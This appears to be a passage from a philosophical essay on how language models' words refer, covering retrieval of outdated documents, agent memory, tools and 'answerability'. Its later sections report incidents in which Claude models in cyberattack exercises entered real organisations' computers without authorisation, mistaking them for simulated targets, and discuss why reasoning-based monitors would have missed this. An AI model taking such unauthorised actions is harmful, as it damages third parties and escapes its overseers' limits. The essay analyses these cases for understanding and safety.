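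In the Pennsylvania example, retrieval adds information from the report to the activations and changes the answer from false to true, but "Pennsylvania" still refers to the same place. The weights also stay the same, so the next user who asks without a search will presumably get "Tom Wolf" again. Even when a page is in the prompt, the answer may not come from it. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) reports that models draw on retrieved documents but also write sentences that those documents don't support.

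### A page about someone the model already names

Shapiro was a public figure before Llama 2's cutoff, so his name was presumably in the training text. A causal chain connects that name to him through old news. The retrieved 2023 report adds a second chain to the same man. It may run through a journalist who watched him take the oath, which Devitt would count as a new grounding of the name. Either chain would have been enough for the model's "Shapiro" to refer to him, if a model's names can refer at all.

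The second chain doesn't change whom the name refers to, because both chains end at the same person. The model only gains a fact about him. Similarly, a woman who reads in the newspaper that an old schoolfriend has become a judge learns something about a person she could already refer to.

Having two chains matters when they lead to different people. Suppose a user asks about Peano the mathematician, and the search returns the website of a dentist with the same name. The chatbot replies that Peano devised axioms for arithmetic and sees patients on Tuesdays. The first claim comes from text about the mathematician and the second from text about the dentist, as in Boghossian's story of the two Pavarottis. Because the user asked about the mathematician, the reply is plausibly about him too, so the second claim is false. The mistake comes from mixing information about two people, not from outdated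 information, so a newer page about the dentist wouldn't correct it.

### A name the model has never met

Imagine that a small town elects a potter called Lena Voss as its mayor in 2026, and that nobody had written about her before the model's cutoff. A user asks who the mayor is, the search finds a report in the local paper, and the chatbot answers that the mayor is Lena Voss. The only chain from Voss to the answer runs through the reporter, the page and the prompt, not through the weights. The chatbot is in much the same position as Luke, who could refer to Peano after reading a single sentence about him.

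Lederman and Mahowald, who compared language models to photocopiers, can explain this case because they count the prompt, along with the training text, among the sources from which a model's words can derive their reference. The chatbot's sentence need not be a copy, however. To account for new sentences, they imagine a simple program that replaces every name in a sentence with a name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name and the rest of the sentence have different causal histories. Similarly, the chatbot gets Voss's name from the page and its ability to build a grammatical sentence around that name from training.

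Voss's case is easier for them than the gardener's tomato, because people had already named Voss and the page only passes the name on. The chatbot itself seemed to name the tomato.

A function-based theory can treat Voss like a new position in Othello. Training could have favoured a general procedure for tracking who did what in a passage, whoever the people are, though it can't have favoured a state for Voss in particular. If the page also mentions her predecessor, a lawyer, and the network's state connects the predecessor's law degree with Voss, the state misrepresents her.

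The model loses the mayor's name once the page leaves the prompt, as it does any name it picks up in a conversation, so the next user's chatbot must search again. The answer on the first user's screen still refers to her. If the same model later calls a character in a story "Lena Voss" without having retrieved anything, the match is a coincidence, and the name in the story doesn't refer to the mayor.

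### Whether a database is only more text

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, suggested diagnoses for blood infections by looking up stored medical facts and rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to illustrate epistemic grounding, and they count language models with external databases as another example. In their view, this only moves Harnad's problem to the database, because its entries are representations too. More books in Chinese wouldn't help someone who can't learn the language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

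The objection defeats the claim that retrieval solves Harnad's problem, but not the claim that names in retrieved text can refer and can pass their reference on. A borrowed name needs only a suitable link to people who already use it, and Luke got that link from a sentence. The word "Voss" in the newspaper's database already refers to the mayor because a reporter wrote about her, so the model doesn't have to connect it to her again.

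Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention a suggestion that the weights work like a knowledge base, since models can answer many factual questions unaided. If so, the objection applies equally to the weights and the retrieved page, so it gives no reason to think a model's words refer less well when it uses the page.

A newspaper does differ from a dictionary, because its reports depend on who governs Pennsylvania, while the dictionary's entry for "governor" would be the same whoever did. A recent report therefore gives the model a causal and informational relation to recent events, which is the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions. It is harder to say whether the second holds, because training a model to answer from passages may give its states the function of carrying information about the governor, or only about what the passage contains. Accurate passages can't distinguish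 these possibilities, since a model that follows the passage also gets the governor right. Outdated passages can at least show whether the model's answers follow the passage or the actual governor.

### Outdated documents against correct memory

For this kind of test, *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 official recommendations and rules that have since been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies.

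The team asked each question with and without an outdated document, which was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. They counted an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without the document and wrong with it, so the measure excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

With a neutral heading and no instruction about the document, the outdated line overturned 37% of the correct medical answers from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 30% of those from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document over conflicting prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. With that instruction, the figures across all four fields and two larger models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly without a document, but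 an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

The figures from the instructed prompts partly measure obedience, since a model that gives the old recommendation has done what the prompt asked. Those from the neutral prompts are better evidence of what happens when a search engine returns an old page. But a one-line document leaves out the context that might help a careful reader notice that a page is old.

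Ahmed and colleagues contrast these results with those for current documents, which corrected 97–100% of the models' wrong answers to medical questions. They conclude that models can use retrieved evidence but don't rely on it selectively. However, the outdated documents were tested on different questions, which the models had already answered correctly. The models may have resisted some of these documents because they were more confident in those answers, rather than because they detected that the documents were old.

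In another test, the team asked the two small models to label each recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When it then had to answer the questions and follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly unaided. Evidently, the label a model gives in one prompt needn't affect its answer in another.

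### A date and a limit

An old document can still be current. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The document's recommendation still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one. The score was the share of answers giving the old recommendation on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

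| Model | Dates only | With a sentence stating when the advice expired | With the same information in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models apply an explicit limit almost perfectly, but dates alone hardly affect them. The first column may reflect missing knowledge as well as a failure to use dates. Advice from 2015 may still be good in 2026, so to tell that it has expired, a model needs to know that someone withdrew it, and when. The later columns supply this information, so the model only has to compare two dates.

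The team then examined how the date affects processing inside the two large models, using up to 20 cases in which each model switched correctly. They ran each prompt once with the earlier date and once with the later one, then copied the activations at the date's position from one run to the other. This moved the preference between the two answers by 23.08 logits in Qwen and 7.82 in Llama. (A logit is a unit on a logarithmic scale of odds, and a change of 7.82 logits multiplies the odds by about 2,500.) Copying the activations for the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

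The size of these shifts is unsurprising, because the team made the copy at the first layer, where it does nearly the same thing as typing the other date, which moved the preference by 23.07 and 7.78. Their results for later layers are more informative. About three-quarters of the date's effect had reached the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins, by layer 39 in Llama, and four-fifths by layer 63 in Qwen. Some of the attention components that carried it also helped the models compare ordinary dates and plain numbers. So the models seem to apply an expiry date with the same general machinery they use to find the larger of two numbers, and there is no sign of a special state that represents advice as expired.

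### Old and new passages together

A search often returns old and new pages at once. *ViAdminShift* tests this case with pairs of passages about Vietnam's reform, each passage true at its date. Some come from Wikipedia articles as they stood before and after the reform. Most wards have no article, so their passages are short, dated texts generated from a template.

Seven small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, lacked information about the reform. Given only the new passage, they answered 71–98% of the questions correctly. Given an old and a new passage from the same kind of source, they gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. Adding a date to each passage reduced this by at most four percentage points. Five models that had information about the reform gave outdated answers only 0–5% of the time.

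The models with some memory of the reform also differed from the others in size or in the company that made them, and either difference could explain the result. The result therefore doesn't show that a model needs some memory of a change to choose between two accounts of it, though such memory could help it identify the older passage. A fair test would train one of the small models on news of the reform and compare it with a copy without that training.

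When the same five models answered the full set of questions from memory, 8–47% of their answers were outdated, even though the models had already learned about the reform. The passages seem to have helped them use that information, as a date in the question did for many models.

The wording of the passages matters too. When the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one came from the template, the small models gave outdated answers to 32–62% of the questions, and the other five models to 1–16%. The template states plainly which ward belongs to which province, whereas an encyclopaedia article may mention it in a paragraph about something else. Even with the new excerpt alone, some of the small models gave outdated answers to as many as 34% of these questions. Models may therefore sometimes follow an old page over a new one because the old page is easier to read.

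### Agents that adopt a page's date

Sometimes the agent finds an accurate page but takes the wrong information from it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 320 questions in Chinese whose answers change from day to day or month to month, and paired each with a program that fetches the correct answer from a website at test time. They tested eight models over six days in January 2026. The best, Doubao-Seed-1.8, was right 46.5% of the time.

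One question mentioned an institute founded in a certain city on October 28, 2025, and asked which exhibitions were starting "this month" at that city's museum. The agent had to identify the city, Shenzhen, and then look up the museum's programme for January 2026, the current month according to its system prompt. It found the city but searched for exhibitions starting in October 2025. The user's "this month" still referred to January, but the agent had used the date of the institute's founding instead of the date of the conversation.

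Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion. They argue that it explains why all eight models did worse on questions with one intermediate step than on those with two or more. Longer questions, they suggest, force a model to plan and so to keep the dates separate. To test this, they added a warning to the system prompt that the current date takes priority over retrieved ones. Accuracy on the one-step questions was then 40.4%, which they take as confirmation. But it had been 40.2% five days earlier without the warning, and 33.0% five days before that. The models now did better on one-step questions than on longer ones, mainly because accuracy on the longer ones fell from 44.1% to 37.3%. Day-to-day variation could explain all of these changes.

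A separate test with one Qwen model modestly supports the explanation. Telling the model to distinguish retrieved dates from the current one raised its accuracy from 28.2% to 30.6%. Confusion about time in general, including searches for a literal date on pages that use words like "yesterday", accounted for about a fifth of the more than 7,000 failed attempts that the team analysed. Another fifth came from agents that relied on the short extracts in the search results and never opened the page. The search engine may have stored those extracts before the page was last updated.

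### An agent's own outdated notes

Some assistants keep notes on earlier conversations and search them later. Like any other document, these notes can go out of date, often without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In another, a user who cycles to work later reports a broken leg.

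The team tested each change with three kinds of prompt: a direct question, a question that assumed the old situation, and an ordinary request whose answer depended on the new one. For the cyclist, they might ask whether the user still cycles to work, for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day, and for a commuting plan for the week. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2% overall. On changes like the move to Portland, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but resisted the false assumption only 30% of the time.

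LightMem, a memory system that the team examined closely, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions. When it did, it still answered 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the misleading ones wrongly. It kept the old note alongside the new one. When a new remark arrived, the system found the old note 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of the notes it found as needing an update.

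Chao and colleagues therefore built a system that checks each new remark against related notes and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each note, or to mark the matter as unknown. With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, the overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the direct and misleading questions. On ordinary requests, the system scored 32% for changes like the move and 43% for changes like the broken leg, below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

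Not all of these notes had become false. A broken leg makes cycling a bad suggestion this week, but "cycles to work" may still be true as a description of the user's habits, and a system that deleted the note would have to learn it again after the leg healed. As with the old map of Paris, whether the note is wrong depends on the time it is supposed to describe, but it is about the same user either way.

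### When a page gives tracking

A retrieved page has a date of its own, and the limit on what frozen weights can carry about a later world applies to it too. Let D be a page that somebody wrote at time s, after the cutoff, and let W_s be the world up to then. If nothing later affected the weights, the page or the choice of page, the earlier reasoning gives

I(W_t; Θ, D) ≤ I(W_t; W_s)

In the imaginary country where power changes hands with a probability of 10% a year, three-year-old weights can carry at most 0.20 bits about which party governs. A one-year-old page raises the limit to 0.53 bits, because the limit now depends on the page's date instead of the training cutoff. But the page would be the same if the government had fallen last month, so the answer still doesn't track the government.

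An answer tracks a fact only if a change in the fact changes the answer. Somebody must publish the change, the system must fetch the new page and rank it above older ones, and the model must follow it. The experiments with outdated documents and mixed passages show how often the last step fails. Ranking is also difficult, because the newest page isn't always the right one. On 897 questions about news, Syed and colleagues found that favouring recent passages lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%. Favouring passages from the time the question was about raised accuracy to 48.8% when the researchers supplied that time, but only to 45.9% when software had to work it out from the question.

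Ahmed and colleagues tried a ranking that gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a small bonus for words indicating that a document replaced an earlier one. The ranking reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but it never chose the current document when they were wrong.

A chatbot that opens the state government's website whenever someone asks about the governor can track who holds the office, with a delay until the staff update the site. If it instead searches a folder of reports that nobody has added to since 2023, it only gets a later cutoff.

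## The agent connected to real systems

A thermometer's reading changes without anyone editing it, unlike a state government's web page, which names the new governor only after somebody updates it. Suppose a chatbot can request readings from a thermometer in a greenhouse, and a user asks at noon whether the tomatoes are too hot. The harness fetches the reading and adds the text "38.2 °C" to the input. If the greenhouse had been fifteen degrees cooler, the text would have been different, and so presumably would the answer. The answer tracks the temperature even though the weights have not changed.

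Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and use this feedback to adapt what they do. A chatbot that reads a greenhouse thermometer once hardly qualifies. It would qualify if it opened the vents, took another reading and opened them further based on that reading, with the harness running the loop without human intervention.

### What a tool adds to frozen weights

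The earlier limits on what a frozen model can carry about a later world depended on the date of its newest input. A tool's result can date from the moment of the question. Let R be the result of a fixed request at time t. If the weights depend only on the world up to the cutoff, W₀, the same reasoning as before gives

I(W_t; Θ, R) ≤ I(W_t; W₀) + I(W_t; R | W₀)

The last term is how much the result would tell someone who already knew everything about the world up to the cutoff. For a working thermometer, it is positive if the question is about the current temperature, but close to zero if the question is who governs Pennsylvania. If a fault makes the thermometer show a number stored at the factory, the term falls to zero. Reynolds calls such a tool decorative, because its output looks like a measurement but doesn't constrain the answer.

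The term is also zero for a calculator, since 17 × 23 is 391 whatever happens in the world. A calculator can correct the model's arithmetic, but it gives the model no information about the present. A clock supplies the date, which the weights lack, although the experiments on verb tenses suggest that parts of the network may not use it.

Running a program can reveal a consequence of the code that the model missed, or it can provide new information about the world. Suppose a model writes a function containing a mistake, runs it and gets an error message. The error followed from the code, so the computer only worked out what the model had not. But the function might instead fail because the developers of a software library renamed a command last week. The error message then gives the model information it could not have obtained by reasoning about the code.

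### An object met only through a tool

Suppose the agent lists a folder's contents and finds a file that the user created an hour ago. Nobody has written about this file, so no chain of uses leads to it through the training text. Yet the agent can open the file, summarise it and return to it several steps later.

People are in a similar position when they see something new. When a woman notices a stray dog in her street, neither evolution nor learning has shaped any of her brain states for that particular dog. She tracks it using general abilities that work for whatever is in front of her. A function-based theorist can use Millikan's relational functions to treat the file the same way. Training favoured a procedure that relates listings to files, and this particular listing determines which file the state represents.

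*Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* develops the comparison with sight into a general account of thought, which it calls the Process View. On this view, a person thinks about an object because the object played the right part in producing the thought, just as she sees a dog because that dog affected her eyes. The image on her retina is a step in the process, and it doesn't have to fit only that dog. According to the rival Determination View, she must have in mind a property that only that object has. The paper argues against this with an example of Donnellan's. A child at his parents' party meets a man called Tom, and later remembers only that Tom was a man at one of their parties. Many men fit that description, but the child can still think about Tom.

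An agent may satisfy both views. Its file's path and a remote computer's address each normally pick out one thing at a time, so in this respect the agent is in a better position than the child.

An agent's access to the world differs from sight in two important ways. Eyes respond continually, whereas an agent gets one snapshot per request, and someone may delete the file between requests. Also, everything reaches a text-only model as text, which brings back the doubt about governors and newspapers, whether the model's state is about the thing or about the report. The paper mentions a general form of this doubt, which goes back to W. V. Quine. A rabbit and its undetached parts always have the same effects, so a causal account alone can't determine which of them a thought is about.

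An agent gives us more evidence about what its internal states represent than a model that only reads about governors. It can list the folder, check the file's size, open it, change a line and read it again. These actions return very different texts, but all of them depend on the file. If one internal state persists throughout and guides what the agent does to the file, it is more natural to say that the state represents the file than that it represents any of the texts. A sceptic can still answer that it represents what the harness will return next. This is analogous to the claim that Othello-GPT represents only acceptable moves, and it is just as hard to refute when the harness works perfectly.

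### Four exercises that were not closed off

Developers test whether a model could help with cyberattacks by asking it to break into computers set up for practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that in three such exercises Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations without authorisation. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and added a fourth incident. One outside partner had built all the exercises. Each prompt described a fictional scenario and told the model that it had no access to the internet, but because of a configuration mistake it did. (The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. In that one, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.)

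Anthropic first said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too much on the models' own statements. The models write out their reasoning before each action, and in it they had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. The assessment attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

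The company is most worried about the case of Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions, described the results as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for the rest. When outside security firms' computers reacted to something the model had done, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

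An internal research model reached the open internet while looking for its practice target, which had shut down on schedule. It tested at length whether this was the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then mistook nearby machines, which belonged to unrelated third parties, for the practice targets of other competitors. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

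Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed, because the company had the same name as the fictional one in its instructions and was reachable from the exercise. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not yet examined it in the same depth.

### The machine in mind and whatever fits the description

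When Mythos 5 wrote that a system was simulated, it may have said something false about a real machine. Or its words and internal states may have been about the simulated machine it thought it was facing, which did not exist.

This question depends on a distinction the philosopher Keith Donnellan drew in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966). Suppose people find Smith's body and, shocked by the brutality of the killing, exclaim "Smith's murderer is insane." They have nobody particular in mind and are talking about whoever did it. Donnellan calls this the attributive use of a description. Later, Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in court. A spectator says "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning Jones. This is the referential use, in which the description only helps listeners pick out the person the speaker has in mind. If Smith in fact killed himself, the first remark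 was about nobody, but the second was still about Jones.

In another of Donnellan's examples, a speaker thinks he sees a man in the distance and asks, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" If the man is carrying an umbrella, the speaker has still asked about him. Even if what he sees is a rock, Donnellan thinks he has referred to it, though his question has no straightforward answer. Reference fails only if nothing is there and a trick of the light deceived him.

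The incidents resemble the umbrella or the rock, because real machines produced the replies that the models used to choose their next steps. An agent would be like the man deceived by the light if it made up a tool's reply and then reasoned about the computer that supposedly sent it.

A practice target is a working computer that the organisers provided and that nobody else depends on. So the mistake was like that of a man who drives off in a stranger's car, thinking it is the one he hired. When he says "this car pulls to the left", he is talking about the stranger's car, and he may well be right about it.

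But the same man also has thoughts about "my hire car", and these are about a vehicle still in the car park. The case for the simulated machines is strongest for thoughts of this kind. A model's goal in these exercises was to get something from the exercise's target, whatever that was, and no outside company's computer fitted this description. The model's belief that a particular machine fitted it doesn't make its use of the description referential. Donnellan points out that someone convinced that Jones is the murderer may still argue that anyone who killed Smith so brutally must be insane. If the real murderer is someone else, and insane, she can claim to have been right.

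The two uses differ in how the speaker would go on if the description turned out not to fit the object. Anthropic's researchers tested something close to this by replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence, using another model to play the outside systems. When the evidence that the systems were real was unmistakable, the research model attacked none of them and always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated. When a message stated outright that a machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always gave up its original plan, and in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated alternative. Similarly, someone looking for their own hire car leaves a car with the wrong number plate and looks for the right one.

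At one point in the Mythos 5 replays, weaker evidence raised the share in which the model said that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. During the original run, the model had remarked five times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though never when it was considering a harmful step. In those five cases, another label for the same machine would have served as well as "simulated". Donnellan treats this interchangeability as typical of the referential use.

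Both answers are therefore partly right, because they apply to different states. The states that tracked a machine's replies were about the real machine that sent them, while the goal was about whatever the organisers had set up. The models wrongly took the two to be the same, which they could do only if both states had content. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake with a name that belonged to a fictional company in its instructions and to a real company on the internet. The coincidence did not make the instructions refer to the real company, just as naming a character Lena Voss would not make a story refer to the mayor.

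Donnellan drew this distinction, and he held that how a description is used depends on the speaker's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models can have such intentions, so they would conclude that a model has nothing in mind in Donnellan's sense. The Process View partly answers this objection. On that view, "she intended to refer to the rock" is shorthand for the rock's role in producing what she said, and the real machines did play such a role in producing the model's output. But the view covers utterances we already count as intentional, so it doesn't show that a model's utterances are intentional. Those who deny that models have intentions can still ask what the model's internal states were about, as they can with Othello-GPT, by looking at what caused the states, what training selected them for and how the model used them.

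Anthropic also looked inside the models with a tool that translates activations into sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up. If the result is correct, the model's text and its internal state contradicted each other about what kind of machine the model was dealing with, which is possible only if both were about the same machine.

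### Inherited and live answerability

The models' states were apparently about real machines, but this did little to correct the models' mistakes. Reynolds starts from this gap. A state can meet the conditions that theories of grounding set for being about something, even if nothing would expose a new error in it.

Reynolds calls an output answerable to its target to the extent that a discrepancy between them can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws the output. For example, a laboratory with calibrated instruments and logs may write "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", and if the figure is wrong, a check is likely to reveal the error. A language model without tools may write the same sentence because figures like this are common in such reports. The sentence has the same meaning and would be true in the same circumstances, but the lead in the sample has no influence on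 whether the model writes it.

Reynolds assesses an "arrangement", meaning the model together with the prompts, documents, instruments, checking programs and people that can affect the output at the time. Assessing the model alone would give it no credit for its thermometer. The arrangement also needs a boundary, because information outside it can't correct the output, and counting that information would give every chatbot credit for all of science.

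A text-only model can still have inherited answerability, which Reynolds calls "derivative". Astronomers corrected one another's tables for centuries, and a model trained on the results benefits from those corrections. Inherited answerability requires that the effects of corrections towards the facts survive in the trained model, so descent from human writing isn't enough. A model trained on propaganda also inherits the effects of many revisions, but the propagandists made them to please an audience or a party rather than to match the facts. Lederman and Mahowald's condition for inherited meaning was weaker, requiring only sensitivity to whether text is intelligible.

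Live answerability requires a current path by which a new discrepancy between the model's output and the world can change that output. Corrections inherited from training don't provide this path, however many there are, because errors that arise after training can't reach the model through them. If a comet brightens unexpectedly tonight, the output of a model trained on every astronomical table won't reflect the change unless the model receives a live report.

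### Five conditions for correcting a new error

A live path doesn't guarantee correction. For an arrangement to be able to detect and repair a new error, Reynolds requires five things:

1. *Target access.* Changes in the target reach the arrangement.
2. *Detectability.* The arrangement can register a discrepancy against a standard it can consult.
3. *Checking-route independence.* The check does not simply repeat the error that it is supposed to catch.
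4. *Attribution.* The discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response.
5. *Effective uptake.* The arrangement can respond with an improvement, and in time.

All five must be present on one connected path, at least minimally, though each can be stronger or weaker beyond that. For example, a monitor might compare a thermometer with a separate standard and correctly raise an alarm when the thermometer drifts, while the staff ignore every alarm. Only uptake is missing, but without it the arrangement can't correct anything. Reynolds counts the staff as part of the arrangement, so it lacks a capacity rather than merely having a low success rate.

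In the 2026 incidents, the models clearly had target access, because replies from real machines reached them. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence, so detection was possible in principle, but the copy doing the task seldom registered it. The research model showed the same bias less strongly. Its reasoning classed 31% of the evidence in its period of testing as real, while a separate copy that saw the items one at a time classed 66% as real.

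The weakest point was the independence of the checks. In the original runs, the main check on a model's conclusion was more reasoning by the same model, with its earlier conclusions in view. Anthropic later tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. Although the monitor was a separate program, it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning, which contained the mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. By contrast, the filters Anthropic uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

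Attribution improved when a message identified a particular machine as live. When the signs were vaguer, the model could still call the whole internet a replica. Uptake failed in replays where Mythos 5 acknowledged that a system might be real but carried on anyway. Uptake also faded quickly. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the latest item in the input, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since.

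The research model's decision to stop shows that its arrangement could meet all five conditions. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the company's name appeared, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, and it never did when the researchers substituted an invented company. Reynolds distinguishes the capacity to correct errors from how often an arrangement corrects the errors that occur, and this model apparently had the capacity but rarely used it.

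Code execution usually does much better. The model can see how the program behaves, a failed test shows that something is wrong, and the error message often identifies the line to rewrite. The computer also runs the code as written, regardless of what the model believes the code does. But if the model writes the tests too, they can easily repeat its mistakes. If it thinks that every fourth year is a leap year and writes both a calendar function and its tests, the function will wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year and the tests will pass. Even good tests check only some of what a program should do, so a program can pass them all and still not be what the user wanted.

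A correction of this kind normally lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the harness saves a note and loads it again.

Developers can also put the checker into post-training, so that the weights shift towards answers that pass. During this training, all five conditions can hold, and the process corrects the model. Once the company freezes the weights and removes the checker, the deployed model keeps only the inherited benefit. It may be much better at arithmetic, but it can't detect whether today's accounts contain a wrong figure. The training adds no live route, but it improves the model's inherited answerability because the checker compared answers with a definite standard rather than with somebody's approval.

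### Predictions that remain untested

Reynolds's basic point is that a state can have content even when nothing would correct it, and this needs no experiment. Experiments are needed to test whether these distinctions help predict how a system will fail. Reynolds's paper proposes some but reports none on real models.

The central prediction is that each addition will help with the tasks that need it and do little for others. Researchers could give a medical chatbot a search tool, a measuring instrument, both or neither, then ask it some questions whose answers are in published guidelines and others whose answers depend on a particular patient's present condition. Search should help mainly with the guideline questions, and the instrument mainly with the patient questions. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against Reynolds's distinction between the routes.

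A second proposed experiment would test the effect of independence by comparing two checking programs with the same accuracy and information, one related to the model it checks and the other developed separately. Reynolds predicts that the checker that is less often wrong when the model is wrong will be more useful. Results from Anthropic's monitors suggest that this matters, but they can't be used to test the prediction because the company didn't match the monitors for accuracy or information. Another experiment would compare a saved copy of a record with live access to the same record, both when the record has been updated and when it hasn't.

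A simpler explanation for most of these expected results is that a system does better when it has more of the relevant information. Reynolds concedes that this would also predict the results of the medical experiment and the one with the updated record. The explanation could fit any result if "information" included how the system checks and uses what it receives. The proposed test is to fix both accounts in advance and see which better predicts the results of new combinations of tools and tasks. Reynolds tried this comparison on simulated data, including cases designed so that the simpler account was good enough or the measurements were too noisy to help. Because the data were simulated, this tests only the statistical method and not the theory itself.

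The Mythos 5 replays count modestly against the simplest version of the rival account. When the researchers gave the model more information that the systems were real, its statements improved but its actions did not. Reynolds can explain this as a failure of uptake. But nobody predicted this beforehand, and the replays are about harmful actions, whereas most of Reynolds's predictions are about correct answers.

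### Whether content requires live contact

If live contact is so important for correction, it might also be the source of content. On this stronger view, a text-only model's states have at best derived content, like a timetable's, and only a system in live contact with things has original content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Cojocariu's complaint that language models lack "proximal coupling" suggests something similar. An agent with a thermometer appears to have the live contact that a text-only model lacks.

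This is too strict as a general requirement. A man can think about his dead sister, and Izzy could think about Peano through a screen. Requiring only live contact at some time would still be too strict, because people today can think about Napoleon though nobody alive has met him. The link that Coelho Mollo and Millière require can likewise be long and indirect.

Live contact isn't sufficient either. The display at a bus stop receives the position of every bus, but its digits mean minutes because people decided they should. The thermometer's "38.2 °C" is also a string of characters that people invented. The reading carries information about the greenhouse whatever anyone decides, but smoke carries information about fire in the same way, and carrying information isn't enough for representation.

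*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests that an inherited link may not be enough for reference without a function acquired through learning or selection. The same seems true of a live link. Connecting a model to a thermometer gives it a new link without giving it a new function. Training that rewards the model for correct results while it uses its tools could supply both, and the model would keep the function after the tools were disconnected.

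Suppose a technician secretly replaces the greenhouse thermometer's live signal with a recording of the previous day's readings. The agent reports 38 degrees, but the greenhouse is at 20. (In the 2026 incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took live systems for staged ones.) If original content required live contact, the agent's state would have lost its content at the switch and would no longer be wrong about the greenhouse. It seems better to say that the state still represents the greenhouse's current temperature and is wrong by 18 degrees.

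The stronger view is right that a frozen model could not think about the user's new file, or about a particular unnamed computer, without some causal connection to it after the cutoff. A tool can therefore let the model think about new objects, as well as keep it up to date on old ones. But the user could also have provided the connection to the file by describing it in a sentence.

### Contact through users

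According to Reynolds, Pepp (2025) suggests in *Reference without intentions in large language models* that chatbots may already have contact with things through their users. When a woman sees brown spots on the leaves of the oak in her garden and types this to a chatbot, the oak affects the model's activations through her eyes and her message. If this counts as contact, an ordinary chatbot has it many times a day without any instruments.

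The suggestion isn't needed for most words. Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that a model's words get their meaning entirely from the language it uses, not from any beliefs or intentions of its own. On this view, "oak" in the model's reply means what it means in English, whoever is typing. But English has no word for the particular tree in the woman's garden. If the reply is about that tree, her message must have connected the reply to it, and a causal-historical theorist should accept this as readily as Luke's reference to Peano.

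Reynolds objects that such contact is inherited, not live. Someone else looked at the leaves, and nothing in the exchange would show the model if she was wrong. With a photograph, the model could find spots that she had described badly or missed.

This is fair for a single message, but a conversation can go further. The chatbot may ask whether the spots have yellow edges, and the woman can go outside, look and answer that they are actually small insects. She is then acting as an instrument, and Reynolds's own rules allow a person who can still check and correct an output to be part of the arrangement. Whether contact through a user is live therefore depends on whether she can still look at what she is describing, which she can't do if it is a tree she saw on holiday last year.

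A user's message can also conflict with what a tool returns. All four of Anthropic's exercise prompts stated that the model had no internet access, which the people behind the exercises mistakenly believed. The model could not have detected this error from the prompts, but it could have from the outside machines' replies. Mythos 5 mostly interpreted those replies to fit the prompt.
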